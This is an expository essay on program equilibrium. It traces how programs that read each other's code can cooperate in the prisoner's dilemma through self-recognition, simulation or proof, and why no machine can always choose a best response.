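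According to LaVictoire and colleagues, McAfee identified a formula in the language of recursion theory, the branch of logic that includes Kleene's theorem, while Howard wrote his program in BASIC. Both programs always give an answer, cooperate with exact copies of themselves and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes cooperating with exact copies as the earliest way for programs that can read each other's code to cooperate in an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. But LaVictoire and colleagues point out that McAfee's and Howard's programs would have defected against each other, even with an interpreter that could run them both, because their texts differed.

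## Does self-recognition support cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma?

Howard tried out his self-recognising program, which he named MIRROR, in an imaginary tournament with a program that always defects. Several copies of each program take part, and every player plays the code-reading game once against every other player. MIRROR cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

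### Two copies in equilibrium

Two copies of MIRROR cooperate, so they get 2 each. If either player switches to a program B with different text, the other player's MIRROR defects. B then gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 2. Each copy of MIRROR is therefore a best response to the other, so the two form a Nash equilibrium of the code-reading game.

The proof needs no information about B. Even if B is very long and predicts MIRROR's move perfectly, its text still differs from MIRROR's. The exact payoffs don't matter either, because the argument requires only that mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the same argument for every prisoner's dilemma.

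Wärneryd (2009) warns in *Observable Strategies* that an argument this easy can mislead unless someone specifies the available strategies. Howard's game specifies them by allowing only programs.

Self-recognition adds a cooperative equilibrium, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. Against a program that always defects, no program can get more than 1, which is what another unconditional defector gets. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of unrandomised moves is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then two programs that ignore their input and always make those moves are an equilibrium of the code-reading game.

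### Dominance among moves and among programs

The dominance argument still holds. Defecting yields one unit more than cooperating against any given move, so when two copies of MIRROR cooperate, neither move is a best response to the other. But the players are choosing programs rather than moves, and a programmer who wants the extra unit has to submit a different text, which makes MIRROR defect.

No program dominates any other. Take two programs, A and B, that have different texts and always give an answer. A third program can store A's text, cooperate with an exact match and defect against everything else. A gets 2 or 3 against this program, and B gets 0 or 1. A program that cooperates only with B reverses the result. Even the program that always defects does not dominate any other, although defection dominates in the original game.

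MIRROR's behaviour is close to what Rapoport recommended, but it rests on a weaker assumption. Rapoport's Row assumes that Column reasons the same way, whereas MIRROR checks and defects if the check fails. Binmore criticised players who can deal only with opponents like themselves. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compares them to a bridge expert who usually loses but says he would have won if his opponents had played "correctly". MIRROR doesn't have this weakness, since it never gets 0 and it gets 3 from a program that always cooperates. However, as Barasz and colleagues note, Binmore's analysis rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

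### Five against five

In Howard's example, the tournament has five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors, so each player plays nine games.

| | Games against MIRROR | Games against defectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each MIRROR** | 4 × 2 = 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 13 |
| **Each defector** | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 9 |

More generally, suppose *k* of the *n* players are copies of MIRROR and the rest always defect. A defector gets 1 in each of its *n* − 1 games. A MIRROR gets 2 from each of the *k* − 1 other copies and 1 from each of the *n* − *k* defectors:

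2(*k* − 1) + (*n* − *k*) = *n* + *k* − 2

Each of *k* copies of MIRROR gets *k* − 1 more points than a defector. A single MIRROR has no copy to meet and ties with the defectors, but two copies each score more than the defectors. Among 100 players, two copies of MIRROR would get 100 points each and the 98 defectors would get 99 each. Adding players that always cooperate would not change the gap, since MIRROR and the defectors both get 3 points from each of them.

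Adding other programs can change the winner. Suppose three copies of a program that cooperates only with the exact text of the unconditional defector join Howard's ten players. Each defector gets 3 points from each newcomer, which brings its total to 18. Each MIRROR gets only 1 from each newcomer and finishes with 16. The defectors now win, although the newcomers themselves get only 7 points each. Howard accepted that there may be no best program for all populations of opponents.

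### Which types can invade?

Howard also argued that a population made up entirely of MIRRORs would be evolutionarily stable, because a small group of invading programs could not exploit it and would die out after a few generations. The argument assumes that offspring have exactly the same program as their parents.

The claim holds against defectors. Suppose defectors make up a share *e* of a large population and players meet at random. A defector always gets 1. A MIRROR gets 2 from other MIRRORs and 1 from defectors, or 2 − *e* on average, which is more than 1 as long as any MIRRORs remain.

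MIRROR can also invade a population of defectors. If its share is *e*, it earns 1 + *e* on average while the defectors earn 1, so it spreads. Programs that always cooperate would die out in the same population. Nakayama reaches the same conclusion with slightly different payoffs. In his game, mutual defection and mutual self-recognition are both Nash equilibria, so that concept alone gives no reason to expect cooperation. Selection gives a reason because only self-recognition is evolutionarily stable. A self-recognising program does as well against defectors as they do against each other, and it does better against its own copies than defectors do against it.

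Nakayama's comparison includes only one self-recognising text, however. Let MIRROR* be a second program that cooperates only with its own exact copies and whose text differs slightly from MIRROR's. The payoffs are then:

| | Always defect | MIRROR | MIRROR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **MIRROR** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **MIRROR*** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If MIRROR* has a share *e* of the population and MIRROR has the rest, MIRROR earns 2 − *e* on average and MIRROR* earns 1 + *e*, so MIRROR earns more when *e* is below one half. Howard's claim passes this test as well, since a small group of MIRROR* players would die out. But a small group of MIRROR players would also die out in a population of MIRROR*. The more common program wins, although neither is better, and the same is true of every other self-recognising text.

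Cooperation is also rare while many types coexist. If *m* self-recognising types are equally common, a player meets its own type with probability 1/*m* and earns 1 + 1/*m* on average. This average is 1.5 with two types but only 1.1 with ten, which is barely better than mutual defection.

In a single game between two people, there is no population to settle on one text. To cooperate through self-recognition, two programmers who have never communicated would have to write the same program, character for character. If they did, neither would regret it, but they can't work out from the equilibrium which program to write. Even if both wanted to cooperate and understood Howard's method, they would probably submit different texts, and their programs would defect against each other.

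### One extra space

Howard recognised that someone could copy his BASIC program, add a few spaces to one line and change the matching DATA line. The new program would recognise itself but not the original. He remarked that groups who cooperate among themselves but not with others who differ only slightly are "scarcely unknown in the real world". Barasz and colleagues describe a population of such programs as an "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

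A related problem is that small copying errors can produce self-sacrificing programs like the one with the extra blank line. With Howard's payoffs, such a program gets 0 against the original, which gets 3. Nakayama shows that these programs are not evolutionarily stable. The population therefore survives the error, but only by eliminating a program that behaved exactly like the others.

A less strict test might accept programs that don't cooperate in return. One such test accepts any program whose text is on a stored list. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programmer would have to list only programs that cooperate back, so the program would merely follow someone's earlier decision about whom to trust.

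Howard suggested that a program compare only the subroutine it uses to play the prisoner's dilemma with its opponent's, and cooperate if the two were identical. The programs could otherwise differ. In Howard's biological comparison, they would share a "gene" for playing the prisoner's dilemma.

He did not explain how a program would tell which subroutine its opponent actually uses. A defector could contain a copy of the right subroutine but never run it, or run it and then change the answer. Tournament rules could prevent this by requiring every program to keep the subroutine in a marked place and letting only that subroutine determine the move. Even then, an extra space inside the subroutine would prevent cooperation.

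Nakayama's programs, which cooperate with their kin, can ignore some of these differences. *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, an earlier version of his paper, constructs a family from a fixed list of redundant instructions, which have no effect on what a program does. Two programs are kin if both consist of the same ancestor followed by any number of these instructions. With two redundant instructions to choose from, an ancestor has two descendants with one addition, four with two additions and 1,024 with ten. To test whether an opponent is kin, a program can remove the listed instructions from the end of its own text and its opponent's, then compare what is left.

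This wider test does not expose the family to exploitation. The added instructions do nothing, so every member behaves like the ancestor and cooperates with the rest of the family, and a program that defects against the family cannot belong to it. Nakayama proves that the family as a whole is evolutionarily stable, since an outsider gets at most 1 from any member, while members get the full reward for cooperation from each other. Harmless additions no longer prevent cooperation, provided they are on the list.

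Members of different families still defect against each other. Nakayama sees this as a natural consequence of cooperation between kin rather than a flaw. But two strangers still face the same difficulty as before, because programmers who work separately will rarely start from the same ancestor.

Wärneryd argues that players don't need to recognise their own kind to cooperate. In one of his examples, players see only which of two groups the opponent's strategy belongs to. The first group contains every strategy that cooperates with members of the first group, and the second contains every strategy that defects against them. The strategy of cooperating with the first group and defecting against the second is itself in the first group, so two players who use it get 2 each. A player who switches to the other strategy in the first group, which cooperates with everyone, still gets 2, and one who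 switches to either strategy in the second group gets 1. The original pair is therefore an equilibrium, even though each player knows only how the opponent treats members of the first group and can't tell whether the opponent is using exactly the same strategy.

In Wärneryd's game the players receive this information, whereas programs would have to work it out from each other's text. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, let programs base their moves on each other's behaviour, but if each program cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent outcomes. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, implies that two FairBots cooperate even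 if they are written in different programming languages. Duclaux and colleagues have since used the proof checker Lean to verify results of this kind for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

Reading an opponent's code has proved difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the most successful entries ignored it.

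### Are two copies really two players?

Howard considered the objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual. If so, MIRROR is only playing against itself, and its success is irrelevant to conflicts between separate people.

Howard replied that the players need to share only the subroutine for the prisoner's dilemma. They could use different programs for everything else, and could even keep different records of past games, as long as they did not consult those records in the prisoner's dilemma. He compared them to twins, who are separate individuals despite having the same genes.

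Nor do the two programs have a common interest, as relatives with shared genes might. Howard illustrates the difference by adding the two players' payoffs together, which gives the payoffs from the point of view of a gene that both of them carry:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Cooperation dominates in this table, so there is no dilemma, but MIRROR's payoffs are still those of the original game. If a player facing a MIRROR could defect without changing its own text, it would get 3 instead of 2, at the other player's expense.

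Howard's other reply uses two programs, P and Q. Each cooperates only with the other and defects against every other program, including copies of itself. P and Q can be almost identical programs with different labels. Each builds its own text as MIRROR does, swaps its label for the other's, and compares the result with its opponent's text. If one player submits P and the other submits Q, both get 2. This is an equilibrium because a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Howard calls it a model of symbiosis.

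P and Q also behave differently from MIRROR in a population. If P makes up a share *p* of the population and Q the rest, P earns 2 − *p* on average and Q earns 1 + *p*. The rarer program earns more, so the population moves towards equal shares, whereas the more common of MIRROR and MIRROR* drives out the other. With equal shares, both P and Q earn 1.5 on average, because half of all meetings are between copies that defect against each other.

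P and Q show that cooperation doesn't depend on the players being identical, but they make it even harder for strangers to cooperate, since the programmers must agree on both the texts and who submits which one. The equilibrium proof for MIRROR answers the objection more directly. It assumes that one player can change programs while the other does not, and that each cares only about their own payoff. That makes them two players in the sense that matters for game theory, even if they choose the same text.

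### The green-beard effect

Evolutionary biologists had considered a similar form of recognition. They imagined a gene that gives its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and makes them behave altruistically towards anyone else with the label. Howard notes that this arrangement is vulnerable to mutants that have the beard but not the altruism.

Suppose everyone has a green beard, and a share *e* of them defect while the rest cooperate with anyone who has one. With Howard's payoffs, the cooperators earn 2(1 − *e*) on average and the defectors earn 3(1 − *e*) + *e*. The defectors earn one unit more whatever the value of *e*, so they take over.

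In Howard's model, the label is the gene itself. A mutation that makes MIRROR defect also changes its text, so the other MIRRORs no longer recognise it. The mutant earns 1 from each of them instead of the 3 that a defector with a green beard would get. In 1988, Howard doubted that the green-beard effect occurred in nature, and thought it even less likely that organisms directly recognise sections of each other's genetic code.

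Wärneryd is also sceptical of the suggestion, made by some economists and philosophers, that human beings can cooperate because their faces or manner reveal their intentions. He argues that evolution would not favour such honest signals in a prisoner's dilemma, for the same reason that it would favour defectors with green beards. Players who described their own strategies to each other would have an incentive to lie.

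MIRROR is safe from this kind of deception only if the text it receives is the program that its opponent actually runs. The rules of Howard's tournament guarantee this, and Nakayama limits his model to "honest players". If a defector could hand over MIRROR's text but run its own program, it would get 3 against every MIRROR it played.

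## What happens when two programs simulate each other?

MIRROR never runs its opponent's text. Howard first considered a more obvious approach, in which a program runs its opponent's text to find the opponent's move and then chooses a reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, choosing the best response this way is pointless because the best response is always D. Copying the opponent's move is more useful. Against a copying program, an opponent that always cooperates gets 2 and one that always defects gets 1, so the opponent does better by cooperating.

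### The regress

To find out what program B will do, a copying program A must run B on the input that B will actually receive, which is A's own text. If B is also a copying program, the following happens:

1. A starts running B on A's text.
2. The simulated B starts running A on B's text.
3. The simulated A starts running B on A's text, as in step 1.

Each run needs the result of the run inside it, and there is no innermost run, so neither program ever outputs a move. If any level did produce a C or a D, every level above would copy it, whereas in Morgenstern's story each further step of reasoning reversed Holmes's decision.

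The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in a conversation with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), that the problem arises because both players submit programs at the same time. If one player published a copying program first, the other could reply with a program that just prints C, and both would get 2.

Howard's time limit stops the programs, but neither has computed what the other will do. Suppose it takes ten steps to simulate one step, and each program has a limit of a million steps. A can run B for at most 100,000 steps. In that time the simulated B can run A for 10,000, and the levels below get 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. When time runs out, no program at any level has produced a move.

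Each program therefore needs a fallback move. Two copying programs always play their fallbacks, so they defect if the fallback is D and cooperate if it is C. But a defector can exploit a copying program whose fallback is C by idling for 200,000 steps before printing D. The copying program runs out of time before its simulation reaches that move, so it plays C and receives 0.

### Faster and slower programs

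A program can forecast its opponent's move if it has much more computing power. Howard imagined "superior" programs on a fast computer and "inferior" ones on a slow computer, so a superior program always has time to work out what an inferior one will do. His superior program, TAT-FOR-TAT, plays the same move it forecasts its opponent will make.

When TAT-FOR-TAT plays an inferior program, their moves always match, so the payoffs of 3 and 0 can't occur. The inferior program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. It therefore does best to cooperate, despite the dominance argument for defecting. Howard compares this to Newcomb's problem, with TAT-FOR-TAT as the predictor.

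Howard then described how to write a program for the slow computer if the programmer has a listing of TAT-FOR-TAT. The program stores the listing and cooperates with any opponent whose text matches it. It also cooperates with copies of itself and defects against all other programs. Two superior programs don't have time to simulate each other, so Howard assumed that they recognise their own type as well.

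Suppose there are two copies of TAT-FOR-TAT and two copies each of three types of inferior program. Each of the eight players plays seven games. Each copy of TAT-FOR-TAT gets 2 points in every game, for a total of 14. Each inferior program gets 4 points from its two games against TAT-FOR-TAT, 2 from its game against its twin and 4 from its four games against the other inferior types, for a total of 10. If a ninth player always defected, it would get 8 points, while the others' totals would rise to 15 and 11.

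The superior programs do well partly because of their speed and partly because the inferior programs recognise their text. A version of TAT-FOR-TAT that defected whenever it forecast C would get a payoff of only 1 from the inferior programs, because they would not recognise its text. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, later studied games with a similar imbalance, in which only one player can simulate the other and has some payoff deducted for doing so.

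Howard calls TAT-FOR-TAT a first-level strategy in Nigel Howard's theory of metagames, in which players choose rules for responding to each other rather than choosing moves directly. Row has four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy Column, or do the opposite of Column. If Column cooperates, Row prefers always defecting to copying, so cooperation is not yet an equilibrium. It becomes one at the next level, where Column can cooperate if Row's rule is to copy and defect otherwise, which is how the inferior program treats TAT-FOR-TAT.

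### A hierarchy with no top

Still faster computers could run "extrasuperior" programs. Howard also described a hierarchy without a time limit, in which programs may run for any length of time, provided they always stop. A program at level *N* simulates the first *N* steps of its opponent's run. If the opponent stops within those steps, the program copies its move. Otherwise, it plays D.

If, as before, simulating one step takes ten, a program with *N* = 1,000 needs roughly 10,000 steps. A program with *N* = 20,000 can simulate it to the end and forecast its move. The first program cannot forecast the second, because it simulates only the first 1,000 steps of a much longer run. But the second program takes about 200,000 steps at most, so a program with *N* = 400,000 can forecast it. There is no largest *N*, and Howard concluded that for every program there is another that can forecast it,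 but no "godlike" program is superior to all the rest.

The same is true of programs outside the hierarchy. For any program that always stops, someone can write a rival that stores the program's text, runs it to the end whenever the two meet, and plays D against every other program.

Forecasting does not lead to cooperation within this hierarchy, however. When two of its programs meet, the one with the smaller *N* runs out of steps and plays D. The other correctly forecasts D and copies it. Two programs with the same *N* both run out and defect. Making C the fallback would make them cooperate, but it would also let slow defectors exploit them, as before.

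### Can someone always evade a prediction?

Philosophers had already debated a similar problem in the 1960s. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a person whose main aim is to do something other than what a predictor expects. If there were two options and the person chose at random, the predictor would still be right half the time. The person would do better to work out the prediction and choose the other option.

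Scriven argued that nobody could predict a person determined to defy prediction, provided that person had all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implied. If the information implied that the person would turn left, the person would work this out and turn right. The information must therefore imply a false prediction or none at all. The predictor can't solve this by anticipating the switch and reversing the prediction, because the person can replicate that step too. Scriven added that a computer could easily be programmed to behave this way, and concluded that a system can be fully determined by physical laws yet unpredictable, even in principle.

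In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the evader can both have enough computing time. The predictor needs enough to finish its prediction, or its failure shows only that it was too slow. The evader needs enough to replicate that prediction. But the time each needs depends on how much calculation the other does. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the "Compatibility Premise" and found no reason to accept it.

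Suppose simulating a program takes ten times as many steps as the program itself uses. A predictor with a million steps can predict an evader that uses 100,000. To replicate that prediction, the evader would need ten million steps, and the predictor would then need a hundred million. They can't both finish their simulations, because two numbers can't each be ten times the other. The prediction succeeds if only the predictor finishes, but otherwise the predictor can only guess.

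Lewis and Richardson thought the premise was easy to miss because two similar claims are true. For any evader, there could be a predictor with enough time to predict it, and for any predictor, there could be an evader with enough time to evade it. These claims don't imply that a predictor and an evader could both have enough time against each other. Howard's hierarchy has the same structure, since every program in it can be forecast by some other program, but none can forecast them all.

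Lewis and Richardson also considered an evader who can calculate for as long as necessary. If the evader can be unlimited, so can the predictor. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must calculate for ever, which they denied is possible even in principle.

Their reply is convincing for players who predict only by simulation, because simulating a run takes at least as many steps as the run itself. But unlike Scriven's evader, copying programs are meant to match each other's moves, so a correct forecast would not be self-defeating, and they only need a way for the simulation to end.

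### Charging for computing time

Tennenholtz prevented the regress by allowing only programs without loops. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allowed any Turing machine but discounted payoffs for computing time. If a program takes *t* steps, its player's payoff is multiplied by δ*ᵗ*, where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹². At that value, a billion steps reduce the payoff by about 0.1%, and a trillion steps reduce it by about 63%. A player whose program never stops gets 0.

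In Fortnow's equilibrium, each program checks whether its opponent has the expected text. If the text matches, the program plays the agreed move. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and chooses the reply that gives the opposing player the lowest payoff. A player who submits a different program is therefore punished if that program stops and gets 0 if it doesn't. The regress now helps sustain the equilibrium, because a deviating program that tries to simulate its opponent never stops.

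The punishment can also be harsher than usual because the punishing program can simulate its opponent's move before choosing its own. In matching pennies, a deviator would always lose. Fortnow shows that this can produce an equilibrium even in a game that normally has none. Two players each name a whole number, and the player with the larger number wins 100, or they get 50 each if the numbers are equal. The ordinary game has no equilibrium because a player can always name a larger number than the other. In Fortnow's version, each program prints 1 if it recognises the other. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and prints the opponent's number plus one. A deviator gets 0, so the players split the prize, minus a tiny deduction for computing time.

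This method still depends on recognising an exact text. Two slightly different versions of Fortnow's program would not recognise each other, and each would simulate the other forever. Both players would then get 0, which is worse than the 1 they would get from two incompatible versions of MIRROR.

### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simpler solution that does not compare texts. The program occasionally cooperates without looking at its opponent:

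```
with probability ε: play C
otherwise: run the opponent on this program's text and copy its move
```

When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of stopping immediately with C. The levels above copy that C, so both players always cooperate. The probability of exactly *k* simulations is (1 − ε)*ᵏ*ε, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε. The process could run for any length of time, but the probability that it never stops is zero.

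A larger ε saves time but makes the program easier to exploit. It cooperates with probability ε against an unconditional defector, so the defector averages 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε under Howard's payoffs.

| ε | Average number of simulations between two copies | Defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 |

More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability *p* gets 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*. If ε is less than one half, this rises with *p*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. It can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both. Two copies of Oesterheld's program are therefore in equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for defecting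 against a cooperator, which raises the limit on ε to two thirds.

The program resembles TIT-FOR-TAT, with the random C as the first round and each simulation as a later one. Since it responds only to what its opponent does, an extra space in the opponent's code or a different programming language makes no difference. Oesterheld also proves that the program cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. However, MIRROR defects against the program.

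Filan objects that simulating back and forth a hundred times is wasteful when two copies are certain to cooperate. Oesterheld replies that a good compiler could detect this and skip the intermediate runs. Filan also asks whether the program should cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates, since it could get 3 by defecting. Oesterheld is less sure that cooperating here is a mistake. The opponent's programmer may have chosen at random from a list of programs: one that always cooperates, one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, and so on. A program facing the first might then be in a simulation run by the second, which would punish it for defecting.

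### Three or more players

The regress returns if there are three players and each program simulates both of the others. With ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new runs on average, those start 3.24 more, and the average keeps growing. A calculation in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) implies that the process has a one in nine chance of stopping.

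The programs avoid simulating each other forever by deciding the depth in advance. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is 0, it makes an opening move. If the count is 3, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened lists with counts of 0, 1 and 2. The results look like the record of a three-round game, and the program uses them to choose its next move. The simulations must end because the count falls at every level. Many of them are duplicates, so the programs need to store their results to keep the average running time finite.

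If all the programs share the same list, this method can support any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects while the other two cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. Any two pirates can stop this by each hiring a lawyer, which gives all three pirates 9. The threat of lawyers keeps everyone cooperating, provided the two pirates would hire them at the same time.

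Without a shared list, they can't coordinate this way. Suppose the first pirate defects three quarters of the time. Each of the others can detect this in at most three quarters of their own runs, and they do so independently, so both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. When both do, the first pirate gets 9. The rest of the time, the first pirate gets 14 from defecting or 10 from cooperating, which averages 13. The overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 from always cooperating. The others do slightly better by defecting in response, but the first pirate still gets about 10.66.

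Cooper and colleagues prove that other simulation methods can't solve the problem either, as long as programs don't punish an opponent by refusing to stop. Tennenholtz's programs can get the pirates 10 each, but only by comparing texts. In games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, the method works without shared randomness, even if each program has its own list. In Howard's prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player starts with 1, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if the other player cooperates.

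Some other games require more than one simulation of the same opponent. In one example, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives $6 and can either return $4 or keep everything. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 returns $4. Player 2 gets $2 by always returning $4, but can average $2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time, since player 1 still sends the money three quarters of the time. If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if player 2 returns $4 in both, keeping everything a quarter of the time earns player 2 an average of $1.69. Two simulations are safe here because player 2's program can always return the money without simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which payoffs simulating programs can reach without shared randomness.

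## Can a machine always choose a best response?

Howard's and Oesterheld's programs simulate their opponents in order to match their moves, so a correct forecast can suit both players. In other games, one player wins if the moves match and the other wins if they differ. Binmore concluded that no machine could respond well in every game and against every opponent.

### The requirement

A *perfectly rational machine* R receives a description of a game and the Gödel number of its opponent. The opponent is also a machine, and it receives the same description and R's number. For every game and every opponent, R must stop after finitely many steps and print a best response to the opponent's move. If *r* is R's number, *n* is the opponent's and *G* is the game, then R(*G*, *n*) must be a best response to *n*(*G*, *r*).

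R needs the opponent's number because the payoffs alone often don't determine the right move. The standard example is a game called the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Rubinstein points out that player 1 should play b against a "demanding" opponent, who always goes for the highest payoff. If the opponent is demanding only with weak players, player 1 also needs to know whether the opponent considers player 1 weak. R has all this information, because the opponent's text determines how the opponent responds to R's text.

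R may use unlimited time and memory. The description of the game should be easy to read, with whole numbers or fractions as payoffs, because otherwise R could fail for reasons unrelated to its opponent. Suppose R receives a payoff as a program that prints its decimal digits. If the digits so far are 0.0000, R may never determine whether the payoff is zero or slightly more, and the best move may depend on the answer. Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, showed that when payoffs can be any computable numbers, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every finite game, even though each game has an equilibrium in computable strategies.

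### A contrarian opponent

Suppose that R exists and that it plays matching pennies as player 1, who wins if the coins match. Its opponent is a *contrarian*, a machine with the following instructions:

1. Work out your own number, *c*, using the construction in Kleene's recursion theorem.
2. Run the opposing machine on matching pennies and *c* until it shows a side of the coin.
3. Show the other side.

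In step 2, the contrarian runs R on exactly the input that R receives in the real game. R is deterministic, so the simulated R and the real R do the same thing. There are three possibilities:

- R shows Head. The contrarian then shows Tail, and R's best response would have been Tail.
- R shows Tail. The contrarian then shows Head, and R's best response would have been Head.
- R never stops, so it fails the requirement whatever the contrarian does.

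R fails in every case, so no perfectly rational machine exists.

This is a diagonal argument, like the proof that no machine can solve the halting problem. R fails even though it has the contrarian's complete text. If R computes that the contrarian will show Tail and therefore shows Tail itself, the contrarian will have simulated the same steps and will show Head. If R tries to run the contrarian to the end, each machine simulates the other forever.

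Markose (2003), in *Novelty And Surprises In Complex Adaptive System (CAS) Dynamics*, compares such an opponent to the Liar in Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which uses a sentence that states its own unprovability. The contrarian can reliably defy R only because it can compute what R will do. Similarly, in an argument Markose takes from the economist Robert Lucas, people can frustrate a government's policy only if they can foresee its effects. Markose also argues that players who recognise each other as hostile will respond by inventing actions that nobody could have listed in advance. The proof doesn't establish this, because matching pennies allows only two moves and R fails with both.

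### Opponents that never stop

R would also fail against some opponents that ignore its text. Take any program *m* and input *x*, and consider an opponent that runs *m* on *x* and then shows Head. Suppose a player who never moves counts as showing Tail. R should then show Head if *m* stops on *x* and Tail if it doesn't. Building this opponent and checking R's move would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so R cannot exist.

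R cannot solve this by setting a time limit, because an opponent may move just after the limit. Rubinstein proves a related result about opponents that do read the other player's text. No machine can predict, for every such opponent, whether that opponent will stop when given the machine's own number.

The contrarian example does not depend on this difficulty. If R always stops, so does the contrarian when it plays R. We could give the contrarian a stored copy of R to run instead of its opponent's program, and it would stop against every opponent. R would therefore still fail if the rules allowed only machines that always stop.

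A rule excluding machines that never stop would be hard to apply, because no machine can check whether every entrant complies. Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, modelled players who exchange messages before they play. He could not exclude all the machines that never stop, for technical reasons related to the halting problem. Instead, he set the payoffs so that for each of these machines, some machine that stops does better against every opponent.

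### Which games does the proof cover?

A contrarian can defeat R in any game where each of R's moves is not a best response to some move of the opponent. Its programmer lists one such opposing move for each of R's moves. The contrarian runs R, looks up R's move and plays the opposing move listed for it. In the Battle of the Sexes, the contrarian plays b if R plays a, and a if R plays b, so R always gets 0, though its other move would have earned 1 or 2.

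The proof does not cover the prisoner's dilemma. Defection is always the best move there, so the contrarian can still work out that R will defect, but it has no move that would make defection wrong. A program that prints D without reading its input is therefore perfectly rational in this game. The problem is harder when the game is repeated. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) explains that some computable strategies then have best responses that no machine can compute.

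MIRROR is not perfectly rational, even though two copies of it are in equilibrium. Perfect rationality is defined only in terms of moves, with the opponent's move held fixed.

In matching pennies, the contrarian shows Tail against R, so R should have shown Tail too. But if R's programmer had submitted a program that shows Tail, the contrarian would have shown Head. Every deterministic program that stops loses a dollar to the contrarian, so R's programmer could not have avoided the loss by writing another such program.

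We could instead define a rational program as one that gets at least as high a payoff as any other program would against the same opponent. No program can meet this standard against every opponent either, even in the prisoner's dilemma, because some opponents cooperate only with a program that has one particular text. The limits of computation don't cause this, since such opponents only compare texts.

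### Rubinstein's default moves

R has to work in every game, but Rubinstein considers one game at a time and asks whether a player has a machine that always gives a best response in that game. He also drops the requirement that the machine stop, because a player whose machine never prints a valid move plays the default action. Many of the ideas in his treatment had already appeared in Binmore's work and in Anderlini's *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* (1990).

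In the Battle of the Sexes, a machine that always chooses a best response exists if both players' default is b. The machine computes its own program text, runs the opponent's machine with that text as input, and prints whatever the opponent's machine prints.

| What the opponent's machine does | What the copying machine does | Resulting moves |
|---|---|---|
| Prints a | Prints a | a, a |
| Prints b | Prints b | b, b |
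| Never stops, or prints something invalid | Does the same | b, b |

The players' moves match in every row, so the copying machine always gives a best response. It does so even against the contrarian, because the two machines simulate each other forever and the rules then assign b to both players.

If player 1's default is a and player 2's is b, no machine for player 1 always gives a best response. The contrarian plays the opposite of whatever player 1's machine prints, so player 1 gets 0. If player 1's machine never stops, the contrarian doesn't either, and player 1 still gets 0 because the two defaults differ.

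Rubinstein shows that if the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium, each player has a machine that always gives a best response. The machine simulates its opponent and plays a best response to the resulting action. If the simulation never ends, both players get their default actions, which are best responses to each other. Such a machine also exists if one action is the best response to every opposing action, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

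Rubinstein's example of a game without such a machine gives player 1 a third move. Both players' default is b.

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
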